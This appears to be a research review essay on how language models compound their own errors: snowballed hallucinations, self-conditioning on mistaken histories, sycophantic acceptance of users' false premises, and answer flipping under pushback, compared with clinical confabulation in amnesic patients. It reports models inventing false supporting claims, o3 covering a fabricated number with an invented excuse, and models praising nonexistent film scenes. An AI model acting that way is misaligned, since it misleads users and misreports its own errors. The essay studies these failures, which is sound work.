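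Both models then made false claims to support their wrong answers. GPT-4 denied that 10,733 is prime and gave the factorisation 3 × 3577, which equals 10,731. The researchers tested such claims in a fresh session by asking, for example, whether 10,733 is divisible by 3. On average across the three sets, ChatGPT rejected 67% of its own false claims and GPT-4 rejected 87%. A snowballed hallucination is a false claim that a model makes to support an earlier error but rejects in a fresh session. Missing knowledge cannot explain these claims, because the model had enough knowledge to reject them.

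The prime number questions are the least convincing of the three sets because the wrong first answer and the right second answer are both "no", so a model that simply tended to answer "no" would produce the same pattern. The senator and flight questions do not have this problem, since the models first answered "yes" and then rejected the reason they had given for it.

When the researchers asked the models to think step by step before answering, GPT-4's error rate fell to 4% and ChatGPT's to 9%. But in 55 of GPT-4's 58 remaining errors, it made a supporting claim that it rejected when asked about it separately. A mistake in the middle of the reasoning could therefore lead to more false statements, much as a hasty "no" did. Making the models' choice of words more random did not help.

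All of this happened within single replies by models that are now long out of date. The experiment shows a model inventing reasons for its own answer without prompting from the user. This is close to elaboration, except that no one asked a follow-up question.

### A model's own answer and somebody else's

Measuring the effect of an earlier answer more directly requires hiding that answer. In *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change of Mind*, Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025) put 2,000 two-choice questions about the latitudes of cities to Google's Gemma 3 12B. They then gave Gemma made-up advice, presented as coming from another model, and let it choose again. They left Gemma's first answer in the conversation in some versions and replaced it with "xx" in others.

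Gemma changed its answer 32.5% of the time when the first answer was hidden and 13.1% of the time when it was visible. When the advice was blank, so that the second turn contained no new information, Gemma never changed a visible answer. Showing the first answer also raised Gemma's confidence in it by an average of 0.21 on a scale from 0 to 1.

The researchers tested three possible causes. The first was that Gemma copied its earlier answer without considering the question again. To test this, they gave it a trivial task, picking the even number out of two, and planted the wrong choice in its first reply. Gemma abandoned the planted answer 74.5% of the time, compared with 8.8% for its own answers, which rules out simple copying. The second was that text in the context outweighs knowledge stored in the model's parameters. To test this, they invented cities and listed all the latitudes in the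 prompt, so that the evidence and the earlier answer were both in the context. The effect stayed about the same size, with Gemma changing its answer 33.2% of the time when the earlier answer was hidden and 17.2% when it was visible.

Finally, Kumaran and colleagues told Gemma that the visible answer came from a different model. The effect disappeared: Gemma changed the answer 31.3% of the time when it was hidden and 33.2% when it was visible. Coherence with the preceding text cannot easily explain this, because the answer was still in the text. The researchers suggest that a model treats its own visible answer as a substitute for the evidence that produced it. That would be a sensible shortcut when the answer is well-founded, but a fabricated answer has no evidence behind it.

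In *Self-Correction Bench* (2025), Tsui similarly found that models often corrected an error that appeared to come from outside but missed the same error in their own output. Tsui calls this failure a blind spot and measured a rate of 41.4% for Claude Sonnet 4. The rate averaged 64.5% across fourteen open models, according to *Spectral Origins of the Self-Correction Blind Spot in Autoregressive Generation* (2026), and adding the word "Wait" reduced it by 89.3%. The models evidently could find many of these errors but did not check for them.

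### A history full of errors

Sinha and colleagues examined whether earlier mistakes lead to new ones, whereas Kumaran's experiment concerns whether a model keeps one answer. They gave models a list of common five-letter words, each assigned a whole number between −99 and 99. In every turn the user named one word, and the model had to add that word's number to a running total. The task required no planning or outside knowledge, and all but the smallest models were almost perfect on the first turn. Even so, the best model in this test, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of getting through 15 turns without an error.

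Sinha and colleagues tested whether the decline in accuracy came only from the growing length of the conversation. They rewrote the model's earlier replies so that a chosen share were wrong, then measured accuracy at the hundredth turn. Even with every earlier reply corrected, accuracy was lower than at the start, so length accounted for part of the decline. But accuracy fell further as the share of planted errors rose, an effect they call self-conditioning. Fan and colleagues later used self-conditioning to explain the rising error rates in HalluHard.

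A turn counted as correct if the model added the right number to its previous total, even if that total was already wrong, so carrying an old error forward did not make later turns count as wrong. The new errors also did not support the old ones, since being off by 7 in one addition is no reason to get the next one wrong. Self-conditioning therefore looks more like imitation of a pattern, or inference about an unreliable speaker, than consistency pressure in the strict sense.

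Errors in the history also reduced the accuracy of three larger models, Kimi K2, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-235B, which each have more than 200 billion parameters. After an error-free history, they were nearly perfect at the hundredth turn, so length alone was largely no longer a problem at this size. Sinha and colleagues point out that larger models are better at continuing whatever pattern the context contains, which is a disadvantage when the pattern is a series of mistakes.

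Training a model to reason before answering made a much bigger difference. The accuracy of Qwen3 models trained this way with reinforcement learning stayed stable even when every earlier answer was wrong. Asking an ordinary model to write out its steps was not enough to keep its accuracy stable. The researchers offer two possible reasons. Reinforcement learning may weaken a model's tendency to continue the text in the most likely way, because it rewards success at the task. The models may also have approached each turn afresh, because the context left out their reasoning from earlier turns and their new reasoning did not refer back to their earlier answers.

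The researchers also reviewed published records of AI agents failing at more realistic tasks, such as shopping on a simulated website. They judged that between 20% and 48% of the failures, depending on the benchmark, resembled self-conditioning. They acknowledge that deciding which steps were mistakes is subjective in such tasks, and these figures are much weaker evidence than the results from the running sums.

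### Rejected drafts, repeated mistakes and old plans

Unlike the Qwen3 models, some other reasoning models were not immune. Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Contextual Drag*, tested eleven reasoning models on eight sets of problems in mathematics, science, general knowledge, code and puzzles. They picked problems that strong open models solved only some of the time. They put one or two of the failed attempts into the prompt and told the model being tested to check each attempt before writing its own solution.

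On competition mathematics, most of the open models lost about 10 to 20 percentage points. GPT-OSS-20B, a small model from OpenAI, fell from 51.9% to 17.5% on one contest after a single wrong draft. The leading models of 2025 lost much less. On another contest, GPT-5 dropped from 91% to 85% and Gemini 3 Pro stayed at 99%.

Cheng and colleagues used the Game of 24, where players combine four numbers arithmetically to make 24, to examine what the models took from the drafts. They represented each solution as a tree of operations and measured the difference between two solutions by the number of edits needed to turn one tree into the other. Solutions written after a wrong draft were closer to it than solutions written without one, so the models had kept part of the draft's structure while attempting something new.

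Even when a model was told that the draft was wrong, its accuracy in most of the tests remained well below the level without a draft. In attempts where the model itself had correctly judged the draft to be wrong, the two Nemotron models from Nvidia recovered and sometimes did better than without a draft, but GPT-OSS-20B did not recover. On the contest where it had scored 51.9% without a draft, it solved only 28.5% of the problems after rejecting the draft. The comparison is rough, because a model rejects drafts more often on some problems than on others. At least some models, then, can still be influenced by an error after they notice it.

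These drafts came from other models, which seems to conflict with Kumaran's finding that an answer stopped influencing Gemma once Gemma attributed it to another model. The difference may be due to what the context contained. Kumaran's group showed Gemma a single letter, which has no steps to reuse and so could influence Gemma only as its own earlier choice. A worked solution contains steps that a model can reuse whoever wrote them. A fabricated answer about the violin study could influence later answers in both ways, since it is the model's own and gives it material to reuse.

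In *Pigeonholing*, Nam, Chidambaram and colleagues (2026) studied the effect of repetition. They compared a model's answers to a prompt x with its answers to x plus some extra context c, the same comparison used to define consistency pressure. They call any undesirable difference between the two pigeonholing. In one setup, the context contained one to five earlier turns in which the user had asked the question and the model had supposedly given the same wrong answer, and the user had not corrected it.

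Across six multiple-choice tests and three small open models, one such turn reduced performance by 10% to 42%, and five turns reduced it by 24% to 62%. Performance also fell in larger models. GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro lost an average of 37% on questions about geometric shapes when the context contained their supposed earlier mistakes. A model's success on a problem without the bad context was a poor predictor of its success with it.

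Most of the new errors repeated the planted answer. On a difficult science test with four options per question, when Gemma 2 9B answered wrongly, it gave the planted answer 70% of the time after two turns, 90% after five and 99% after ten. A model choosing at random among the three wrong options would give it a third of the time. The researchers had picked the planted answers at random from the wrong options, so these were not errors the model was already inclined to make.

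The models also became more confident, meaning their answers varied less. Nam and colleagues asked each question 50 times and calculated the entropy of the answers, which is 2 bits if all four options are equally common and 0 if the model always picks the same one. For Gemma 2 9B, the average fell from 0.86 bits with no earlier answers to 0.46 after two, 0.20 after five and 0 after ten. A user who checked an answer by asking again in the same conversation would get increasingly uniform replies and might mistake that for reliability. Asking twice and comparing the answers, which Kalai and colleagues used to reduce wrong guesses, would fail here unless the second attempt was in a fresh session.

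A separate test used claims on controversial topics, such as whether employers should be allowed to track their staff. The models usually gave the same answer to a claim every time. When the context included a reply with the opposite view, falsely attributed to the model, 28% of answers switched, compared with 18% when the view was attributed to the user. On coding problems, however, a wrong suggestion from the user did more damage than mistakes attributed to the model.

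*Breaking Contextual Inertia* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) examines conversations in which the user adds or corrects information. In one example, a user in a hurry asks how to get somewhere, and the model suggests a ride-hailing service. When the user lowers the budget, the model keeps the ride-hailing plan and suggests spending time looking for people to share a car, even though the user is in a hurry. In one test, Llama 3.1 8B solved 78% of mathematics problems when it received all the information at once and 44% when it received the information over several turns.

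Chen and colleagues used GPT-4o to classify the causes of wrong final answers. In this classification, 70% to 90% were attributed to earlier replies rather than a new mistake in the last turn. The researchers attribute this to "contextual inertia", a tendency to stick to earlier reasoning whether or not it is sound. As further evidence, they report that the final answer resembled the previous reply about equally often in successful and failed conversations.

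The 70% to 90% figure supports the diagnosis, but it does not mean that 70% to 90% of errors in ordinary chats come from earlier falsehoods. The researchers only included problems that the model solved more than 70% of the time when it had all the information in one message. This was a reasonable way to exclude problems that were too hard, but it also removed many errors unrelated to the conversation. GPT-4o's category of earlier causes also included replies that were correct when the model wrote them and became misleading later. And GPT-4o judged finished transcripts, whereas Sinha and Kumaran changed the history and measured what happened.

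### From reasoning tasks to invented facts

In most of these experiments, the model could have answered correctly by starting again, for example by redoing the addition or testing whether 3 divides 10,733. When a model has invented a study, no amount of work will produce the true sample size, so the only correct reply is to admit that there is none. Pressure to stay consistent works against that admission, but accuracy scores measure only how it affects right answers.

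The test for snowballed hallucinations also becomes harder to apply. A researcher could ask in a fresh session whether Lindqvist and Marsh ran a study of violinists in 2014. The model might answer "no", say it does not know, or accept the suggestion. Only "no" counts as rejecting the claim, even if consistency pressure produced the names in every case. Zhang's questions about senators are the closest case. GPT-4 rejected 74% of its false claims there, and it made no errors when it thought step by step. But a real senator's college is on record, and the model had evidently learned many of these facts.

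The most relevant experiment on facts found that an earlier false statement had almost no effect on the accuracy of later ones. In *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o write biographies of 183 people. They then changed facts in the first sentence, for instance by moving Harrison Ford's birthday from 13 July 1942 to 14 July 1943, and let the model continue from there. The share of correct facts fell only from 92.0% to 91.5% in the second sentence, and rose slightly from 90.8% to 91.2% over the whole remainder. In the unaltered biographies, a fact was slightly more likely to be false if the one just before it was false (a correlation of about 0.1), but there was no such link between facts further apart.

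This is good evidence that a single factual error does not make a model unreliable in general. It is weaker evidence about elaboration, because Ford's films do not depend on his birthday and the model had learned a great deal about many of its subjects. Every question about the violin study, by contrast, presupposes that the study exists. To test consistency pressure on facts, Zhao's group would have had to plant a false claim that later sentences needed to build on, such as the existence of a film Ford never made, and then ask for the film's plot.

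Zhao and colleagues found that later statements are less accurate for a different reason, which is that the model runs out of facts it has learned well. The share of correct facts fell from 94.5% in biographies of about 100 words to 90.5% in those of about 500. A section about someone's career was equally accurate after a short or a long section on another topic, so the length of the preceding text did not matter by itself. But accuracy was lower when the model wrote 400 words on each of two topics separately than when it split the same total into shorter passages on both. When the topics were early life and career, accuracy was 86.0% for the separate texts and 88.3% for the shorter passages.

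A user who keeps asking for details also pushes a model towards things it knows less well. False details would then become more frequent even without consistency pressure, which is another possible reason for the rise in HalluHard.

*Contextual Drag* contains a further hint that factual questions behave differently. On MMLU, a test of general knowledge, wrong drafts greatly reduced accuracy. Qwen3-32B, for example, fell from 71% to 41% after one wrong draft. Most of the loss disappeared when the prompt stated that the draft was wrong, which made MMLU the exception to the finding about warnings. A wrong fact may have less lasting effect than a wrong method, because a model that rejects it has no faulty steps to reuse. A multiple-choice format also makes recovery easier, because ruling out the draft's answer leaves fewer options.

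Reasoning before answering may help less with fabrications than it did with running sums. The reasoning models Sinha tested could recompute each total from the numbers in the conversation, without relying on their earlier answers. A model asked about the violin study can reason about whether it has a source, but it has no such data to check its answer against. In transcripts that Transluce collected, o3 reasoned before replying and still gave a make and year for the laptop it did not have.

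## Leading questions and challenges compared with requests for detail

Different kinds of follow-up put different pressures on the model. A user who has just read about the 2014 violin study might ask how many violinists took part, ask why the pianists improved less even though the chatbot never mentioned any pianists, or say that the study does not exist.

A request for detail presupposes that the study exists, but the user got that idea from the model and adds no false claim. A leading question presupposes something false that the user introduced. In a challenge, the user questions or disputes what the model said, with or without giving a reason.

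| Follow-up | Example | Reply that goes along with the user | Reply that fits the model's earlier text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Request for detail | "How many violinists took part?" | Give a number | Give a number |
| Leading question | "Why did the pianists improve less?" | Explain the pianists' results | Say that only violinists took part, or add pianists to the story |
| Challenge | "I don't think that study exists." | Withdraw the study | Defend the study |

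Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with the user even when this makes its answers less accurate. Kumaran and colleagues suggest that training on human ratings may encourage it by making models defer too much to other people's views. When a user asks for detail, sycophancy and consistency pressure both push the model to invent a number. When a user challenges the study, consistency pressure still pushes the model to defend it, but sycophancy pushes the model to withdraw it.

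Sycophancy happens to improve accuracy in that case. But a model that withdraws a claim just to please the user would also withdraw a true one, so a withdrawal is little evidence of honesty unless the model stands by its true claims under the same challenge. Some challenges are also leading questions. If the user asks "Surely it was forty-six violinists?" and the model apologises and agrees, it has only replaced one fabrication with another.

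### Falsehoods planted by the user

A researcher at the Rochester Institute of Technology asked ChatGPT about the scene with the Hitler reference in *Good Will Hunting*. The film has no such scene, but ChatGPT described one vividly, according to the researcher's 2026 article on the technology site Stuff. In *What About the Scene with the Hitler Reference?*, Dutta, Datta and colleagues (2025) put the same question to twelve models about 1,000 popular films. They first confirmed that the model knew the film and asked the model for its favourite character and scene. After the leading question, the user added that they meant a scene with an explicit reference to Hitler.

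About 12% of the films mention Hitler. On average, the models confirmed a scene mentioning him in 41% of films after the first question, and in 53% after either the first or the second. GPT-5's rate rose from 46% to 68%. The second message contained no evidence, so persistence alone seems to have changed some models' answers. But the researchers did not test asking the first question twice, and any second attempt gives a model another chance to go wrong. Claude Opus 4 confirmed a scene in only 8% of films, rising to 9%. Since both figures are below 12%, it must have missed or denied some real references.

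The researchers' main test, a "hallucination audit under nudge trial", used falsehoods that the models had written themselves. Five models each wrote two true and two false statements about every film, and did the same for 1,000 novels. In a separate interaction, each model judged whether the statements were true, with the option of saying that it did not know. Finally, a user presented the model's own false statements as favourite scenes. The results for films were as follows:

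| Model | Own statements judged correctly when asked directly | Own false scenes accepted from a user |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 98.9% | 13.3% |
| Grok 4 | 97.1% | 11.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 94.3% | 58.7% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 93.4% | Very few |
| DeepSeek Reasoner | 91.7% | 64.6% |

Gemini and Claude were about equally good at telling their true statements from their false ones, yet Gemini accepted most of the false scenes and Claude hardly any, so a lack of knowledge cannot explain the difference. Gemini and DeepSeek often praised the user's choice of scene and explained why it was so memorable. When a user mentioned Red's failed escape in a laundry truck in *The Shawshank Redemption*, which never happens, DeepSeek called it "gut-wrenching" and discussed what it meant for the film.

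GPT-5 and Grok 4 confirmed an unspecified Hitler scene much more often than a specific false one, even allowing for the films that do mention Hitler. A specific scene can contradict what the model has learned about the plot, whereas a vague question lets it invent something that fits. This can't be the whole explanation, because Gemini and DeepSeek accepted both kinds of falsehood at similar rates. The researchers also acknowledge that they didn't independently check most of the statements. If a model accidentally wrote a true statement when it was meant to write a false one, accepting it later was correct.

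Baxi (2025), in *The Drill-Down and Fabricate Test (DDFT)*, combined requests for detail with a planted falsehood in one conversation. GPT-5.1, as the interviewer, asked nine models to explain a concept such as natural selection, then give an example, then supply a checkable detail such as a date or name. In the fourth turn, it cited a made-up expert, such as Professor Eleanor Vance, and asked the model to evaluate the expert's thesis. The fifth turn tested how far the model would commit to any falsehood it had accepted. Baxi also varied how much of a reference text the models received at the start, and in some conversations gave them none.

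In 18% of the conversations, a panel of three judge models scored the reply about the invented expert below 0.5 out of 1 for accuracy. Baxi argues that a merely cooperative model would accept the expert once but would not invent further details about her. This seems doubtful because a cooperative model would presumably cooperate with the next question too. The fifth turn could have shown how often models elaborate on a planted falsehood, but Baxi reports little about it beyond a weak correlation with the models' overall scores.

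The overall scores themselves have a problem. Baxi concludes that models which reject the invented expert are more robust in general, on the strength of a correlation of −0.82 between accuracy in the fourth turn and the overall score. But the negative sign means that models with more accurate replies had lower overall scores. The reason appears to lie in the formula:

score = (H × C) / (F + 1 − S)

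H is the largest cut to the reference text at which a model stays accurate, and C is its coherence across all the cuts. F is the accuracy of its less coherent replies, and S is the coherence of its replies that are at least slightly accurate. Since F is in the denominator, greater accuracy in the less coherent replies lowers the score. GPT-5 gets 1.00 × 0.69 / (0.98 + 0.31), or 0.53, and Baxi classes it as brittle. If F had been 0.80, the score would have risen to 0.62. The five-turn design is worth reusing, but the ranking doesn't reliably show which models resist fabrications.

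*MM-Snowball* maintains a planted falsehood for longer, in six-turn conversations about photographs. The first two turns ask what the photograph shows. The third presupposes something false, for example by asking why an animal that isn't in the photograph is running. The fourth refers back to the falsehood with a word such as "it", and the fifth asks the model to draw a conclusion from it. In the last turn, the user tells the model to look closely at the image again. GPT-5 judged whether each answer matched the correct one. In the third turn, the correct answer was to reject the premise.

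| Model | Turn 1 | Turn 2 | Turn 3 (false premise) | Turn 4 (refers back to it) | Turn 5 (reasons from it) | Turn 6 (looks again) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seed-1.6 | 66% | 38% | 69% | 64% | 63% | 78% |
| GPT-5 | 68% | 39% | 47% | 52% | 49% | 78% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 62% | 35% | 51% | 24% | 11% | 74% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 60% | 33% | 57% | 27% | 9% | 69% |

Gemini and Qwen rejected the false premise more than half the time when the user first stated it, but rarely did so two turns later. The researchers conclude that as the conversation grows, its text suppresses what the model takes from the image. They infer that the image remains available because accuracy recovers in the last turn. This fits the results, but the later questions also hide the falsehood better. Without testing each question in a fresh session, we can't tell how much of the drop comes from the conversation. Question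 difficulty does matter, since accuracy was already low in the second turn, before the main false premise.

Telling the model to look again may help by directing it to the evidence and by hinting that something is wrong. With the violin study, only the hint would help, because there is no photograph to look at.

### How often models change their answers under pushback

In *Are You Sure?*, Laban, Murakhovs'ka and colleagues (2023) reported what they called the FlipFlop experiment. They had ten models of the time answer questions from seven classification tasks, then challenged every answer, right or wrong. The models changed 46% of their answers on average, and their accuracy dropped by about 17 percentage points. They evidently responded more to disagreement than to a request to double-check. "Are you absolutely certain about that?" changed 24% of answers, while "I don't think so, are you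 sure?" changed 57%.

He, Ramachandran and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling and Predicting Multi-Turn Answer Instability in Large Language Models*, repeated a challenge over nine turns. When the user kept saying "You are wrong", Gemini 1.5 Flash's accuracy on mathematics questions fell from 41% to a low of 29%. When the researchers repeated the question without a challenge, its accuracy varied by less than 3 percentage points, so the challenges caused most of the decline. On a much harder exam, however, GPT-4.1-nano's accuracy rose by roughly 2 points from about 10% under repeated challenges.

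The researchers account for both results with a Markov chain, a model in which the chance of each next state depends only on the present one. Let x be the chance that a right answer becomes wrong in the next turn, and y the chance that a wrong answer becomes right. If accuracy is now A, the next turn's accuracy is

A × (1 − x) + (1 − A) × y

and after many turns it settles at y / (x + y), wherever it began. Suppose x is 15% and y is 5%. Accuracy then drifts towards 25%, which is a fall for a model that started at 80% and a rise for one that started at 10%. An improvement under pressure therefore need not mean that the model thought harder. It may have switched answers more or less at random when most of its first answers were wrong.

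The chain would need another state to represent fabrication. A model that changes its answer from sixty-four violinists to forty-six only replaces one unsupported answer with another, and it corrects the fabrication only if it withdraws the study itself. The multiple-choice questions in these tests seldom offer that option.

In *Time-to-Inconsistency*, Li, Krishnan and Padman (2025) measured how long right answers last under pressure. They used up to eight different follow-ups, including an insult, an appeal to expertise and a claim that most people disagree. Of the 140 test conversations that began with a right answer, 88 contained a wrong one within eight rounds, and the first mistake came at round 5.7 on average. A constant risk of about 12% per round would have produced as many failures, but at round 3.9 on average, so the risk evidently grew as the pressure continued.

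The researchers also found that an abrupt change in content from one user message to the next raised the risk of a mistake. Change accumulated over the whole conversation appeared to protect against mistakes, which they interpret as a sign that models adapt. But conversations that last longer without a mistake also have more time to accumulate change, which may partly explain the apparent protection.

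In *Consistency of Large Reasoning Models Under Multi-Turn Attacks* (Li, Krishnan and Padman, 2026), the same team tested nine reasoning models with the eight follow-ups in random order. All except Claude 4.5 were significantly more consistent than GPT-4o, an older model without this kind of reasoning. Among conversations that began with a right answer, the share that later included a wrong one was 6% for GPT-5.1, 13% for GPT-5.2, 16% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 40% for DeepSeek-R1 and 52% for Claude 4.5. Most of the conversations that included a wrong answer later returned to the right one, often after two or more wrong rounds.

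A specific wrong suggestion ("I think the answer should be…") was the most or second most effective follow-up for every model, while claiming to be an expert was generally the least effective. A suggestion gives the model an answer to switch to. The researchers also sorted the failures into causes such as "self-doubt" and "social conformity", but these labels largely follow the kind of message the user sent. For example, changing an answer after "Are you sure?" counts as self-doubt. The labels therefore describe which messages changed the models' answers better than they explain why.

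Changes of stance on controversial topics are harder to interpret. Ratnakar and Raghavendra (2025), in *The Chameleon Nature of LLMs*, gave three models web search results and asked them 15 questions about each topic, some supporting a premise and others attacking or reversing it. According to a judge model, GPT-4o-mini changed its stance about nine times per conversation and Gemini 2.5 Flash about twice. But a change of stance in this test is not necessarily a contradiction, because a reply about the risks of coffee will naturally sound more critical than one about its benefits, even if both are accurate.

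### Why models both cling and give way

The models in the FlipFlop experiment changed almost half of their answers. Kumaran's experiment shows that the same model can keep its answers in one condition and change them in another. Gemma 3 12B never changed a visible answer when the advice was blank, but when the supposed adviser disagreed, it changed its answer 39% of the time if the answer was visible and 85% if it was hidden.

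The disagreement counted for more than it should have. Suppose a model gives its answer a probability p of being right, and an adviser who is right with probability a picks the only other option. By Bayes' rule, the probability of the original answer becomes

p(1 − a) / [p(1 − a) + (1 − p)a]

This is below one half only if p is smaller than a. An ideal reasoner would therefore switch only when the adviser's accuracy is higher than the reasoner's own confidence in its answer. With two options, an adviser who is right half the time provides no information, so an ideal reasoner would ignore it. But when Gemma's answer was hidden, Gemma usually switched after advice from such an adviser if its confidence was below 0.77. For advisers with 60% and 70% accuracy, the threshold rose to 0.92 and 0.96, when it should have been 0.60 and 0.70.

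When models couldn't see their initial answers, opposing advice moved their confidence on average about 2.6 times as far as Bayes' rule would justify, while agreement moved it by roughly the right amount. Kumaran and colleagues think this asymmetry is more than simple sycophancy, which they would expect to exaggerate the effect of agreement as well. The advice also came from another model rather than the user. The researchers propose that models are generally oversensitive to contradiction and, separately, tend to keep their own answers when they can see them.

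This explains much of the apparent conflict. A request for detail doesn't contradict the model's earlier answer, so nothing offsets the model's tendency to stick with it. A challenge does contradict the answer, and its wording determines how strongly.

It also matters who introduced the claim. Gemma's attachment to its answer disappeared when the researchers attributed the answer to another model, and a model has no such attachment to a false scene that a user introduces. A model that accepts the scene is deferring to the user, even if it then defends the scene enthusiastically. Resisting a user's falsehood and keeping a correct answer also seem to be separate abilities. Claude Opus 4 rarely accepted a false scene, but Claude 4.5 gave up a correct answer at least once in about half of its conversations. Gemini 2.5 Flash accepted most of the false scenes, while Gemini 2.5 Pro was fairly steady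 under challenge. These comparisons are only suggestive because they involve different model versions, and DeepSeek's reasoning models did poorly on both tests.

All ten models in the FlipFlop experiment changed wrong answers more readily than right ones. GPT-4 changed 30% of its wrong answers and 10% of its right ones. Its accuracy still fell because about 88 of every 100 original answers were right. It changed about nine of those and only about four of the 12 wrong ones, some of them to other wrong answers.

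*Beyond In-Domain Detection* (2026) likewise reports that models tend to waver when a conversation starts from a hallucinated answer. In one example, a model wrongly identified a satirical musical about L. Ron Hubbard as *The Book of Mormon*. Its later output mentioned the correct work, noted the contradiction with the earlier answer, and went back to *The Book of Mormon*. A model may therefore abandon a false answer more easily than a true one but still return to it, because the earlier text remains in the context.

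These results suggest that models would withdraw many fabrications when challenged, but they do not show how many. Both studies by Li, Krishnan and Padman excluded conversations that began with a wrong answer, so they measured only how often models abandon correct answers. The FlipFlop experiment included wrong answers, but the models chose from set options, one of which was correct. Models wrote the false film scenes themselves, but on instruction, and were later shown them as a user's claims. None of these experiments tested how a model responds when a user doubts a study that the model invented and presented as real.

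Such an experiment would also have to count partial withdrawals, like o3's excuse that it had miscopied its prime number. In that reply, o3 conceded the disputed point but stayed consistent with everything else it had said. A researcher who counted only changed answers would record the reply as a correction, even though it added a new fabrication.

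## Provoked, spontaneous and secondary confabulation in patients, and how far they fit models

When a user caught o3 giving a false prime number, the model claimed to have miscopied the real one. Patients with damaged memories sometimes make similar excuses, which clinicians call secondary confabulation. Clinicians also distinguish false memories provoked by a question from spontaneous ones, which a patient produces unprompted. If these categories fit models too, more than a century of clinical work could help predict when a model will add to a fabrication.

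### Four forms of confabulation

In 1901 the German psychiatrist Karl Bonhoeffer described two kinds of confabulation. In momentary confabulation, which he also called "confabulation out of embarrassment", a patient covers a gap in memory with a false statement, usually in answer to a question. In fantastic confabulation, a patient tells dreamlike stories that could not be true. Berlyne kept both terms in 1972, but said that momentary confabulations were always provoked and consisted of true memories moved to the wrong time.

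Michael Kopelman's 1987 paper *Two types of confabulation* made the trigger the dividing line, with provoked confabulation on one side and spontaneous confabulation on the other. A review, *Substance abuse and susceptibility to false memory formation* (2023), describes these as the most used terms today. But researchers apply "provoked" both to a false answer in conversation and to a wrong word in a memory test, which turn out to have little to do with each other. Nahum, Bouzerda-Wahlen and colleagues (2012), in *Forms of confabulation*, therefore used four categories that their co-author Armin Schnider had proposed in 2008:

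| Form | What the patient does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Intrusions, or simple provoked confabulations | Adds wrong words when recalling a list | A woman gave 37 wrong words in a word-list test but never confabulated in conversation |
| Momentary confabulations | Makes false statements in conversation, usually in answer to a question | A woman invented unrealistic plans for the day when staff asked, but never tried to carry them out |
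| Behaviourally spontaneous confabulation | Acts on false memories and is disoriented | A woman left a test session to watch her young children, who were in fact adults |
| Fantastic confabulations | Tells stories that conflict with common notions of reality | A man said that soldiers had landed in his garden by helicopter to kill him because he was a spy |

The first three examples come from *The mechanisms of spontaneous and provoked confabulations* (Schnider, von Däniken and Gutbrod, 1996), and the last comes from Nahum and colleagues.

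Researchers disagree about whether provoked and spontaneous confabulation are separate disorders. Several groups in the 1980s and 1990s treated spontaneous confabulation as a more severe degree of the provoked kind. This was partly true by definition, because they reserved "spontaneous" for spectacular or severe confabulations. Dalla Barba and La Corte (2015) argue in *A neurophenomenological model for the role of the hippocampus in temporal consciousness* that sorting confabulations by trigger can separate cases that belong together. Most of the confabulations in their group's studies were habits or repeated events that the patient mistook for a single occasion, whether or not a question had provoked them.

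### The double dissociation

Schnider and colleagues tried to settle the matter by studying 16 severely amnesic patients at a hospital in Bern. To keep severity out of the definition, they classified a patient as a spontaneous confabulator only if he or she had acted on a false belief at least once. A patient who said he was going to address parliament qualified only if he also acted on the belief, for example by packing a suitcase for the trip. Six patients met this criterion. To measure provoked confabulation, the researchers counted intrusions, which are words that a patient "recalled" from a list that did not contain them. Healthy adults average about one intrusion over the whole test, and 11 of the 16 patients exceeded the normal range.

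The six patients who acted on their beliefs did not differ from the other ten in how many intrusions they produced. They should have produced more if spontaneous confabulation were just a severe form of provoked confabulation. The woman who walked out to watch her children, whom the researchers judged the most severe spontaneous confabulator, produced no intrusions. The woman with 37 intrusions was very forgetful, but she was fully oriented and soon managed her daily life independently. This pattern, in which some patients have only one symptom and others only the other, is called a double dissociation and suggests that the two symptoms have separate causes.

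The researchers then looked for a cause. They showed patients 120 pictures, some of which recurred, and asked them to say when a picture had already appeared. An hour later they repeated the test with many of the same pictures, changed which ones recurred, and told the patients to forget the first run. A patient who could not tell the two runs apart would now "recognise" pictures that had appeared only in the first. The score was

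(false alarms ÷ correct recognitions in run 2) − (false alarms ÷ correct recognitions in run 1)

A patient with 36 correct recognitions and 4 false alarms in the first run, then 32 and 20 in the second, would score 20/32 − 4/36, or about 0.51. Every spontaneous confabulator who took the test scored higher than every other patient and every healthy control. The amnesic patients who did not act on false beliefs scored much like the controls. The number of intrusions was not significantly related to this score.

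These results come from only five spontaneous confabulators, because the sixth had left before the researchers devised the test. But Nahum and colleagues found the same difference with a similar test in 29 patients, ten of whom acted on their confabulations. Those ten averaged 0.52 and the others 0.18. Schnider's group attributes such acts to a failure to filter out memories that are irrelevant to the present.

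Intrusions were harder to explain. In the 1996 study, patients with more intrusions also recalled more of the correct words and did better at listing words under given rules. Schnider and colleagues suggested that these patients were searching a deficient memory more broadly, and so retrieved more words, both right and wrong. Kalai and colleagues found a similar trade-off in models, where a safeguard against guessing reduced both wrong and right answers. However, the larger study found no link between intrusions and any other test score, so the broader-search explanation remains tentative.

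The double dissociation between provoked and spontaneous confabulation is weaker evidence about chatbots than the word "provoked" suggests. Schnider measured provoked confabulation by counting the wrong words patients produced when recalling a list they had just heard. A chatbot that invents a sample size is making a false statement in answer to a question, which is more like a momentary confabulation.

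### Princess Lolita and 13 March 1985

The idea that patients confabulate to fill gaps in memory dates back to Bonhoeffer, who described confabulation out of embarrassment. Testing this idea requires questions that patients cannot know the answers to. Schnider and colleagues mixed 15 real questions, such as "Where is Los Angeles?", with 15 about people, places and things that do not exist, such as "Who is Princess Lolita?" and "What is a water-cove?" They told the patients only to answer as well as they could.

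| Group | Average number of invented items answered, out of 15 | Median | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy controls | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0–3 |
| Spontaneous confabulators | 3.2 | 1 | 0–8 |
| Other amnesic patients | 1.1 | 0 | 0–6 |

The groups did not differ significantly, and nine of the 15 patients who took the test answered none of the invented questions. The researchers concluded that confabulators have no general tendency to fill gaps. That conclusion is fair for the typical patient, but the study was too small to rule out the tendency in some. Three patients answered more invented questions than any control did, and they included the two with the most intrusions.

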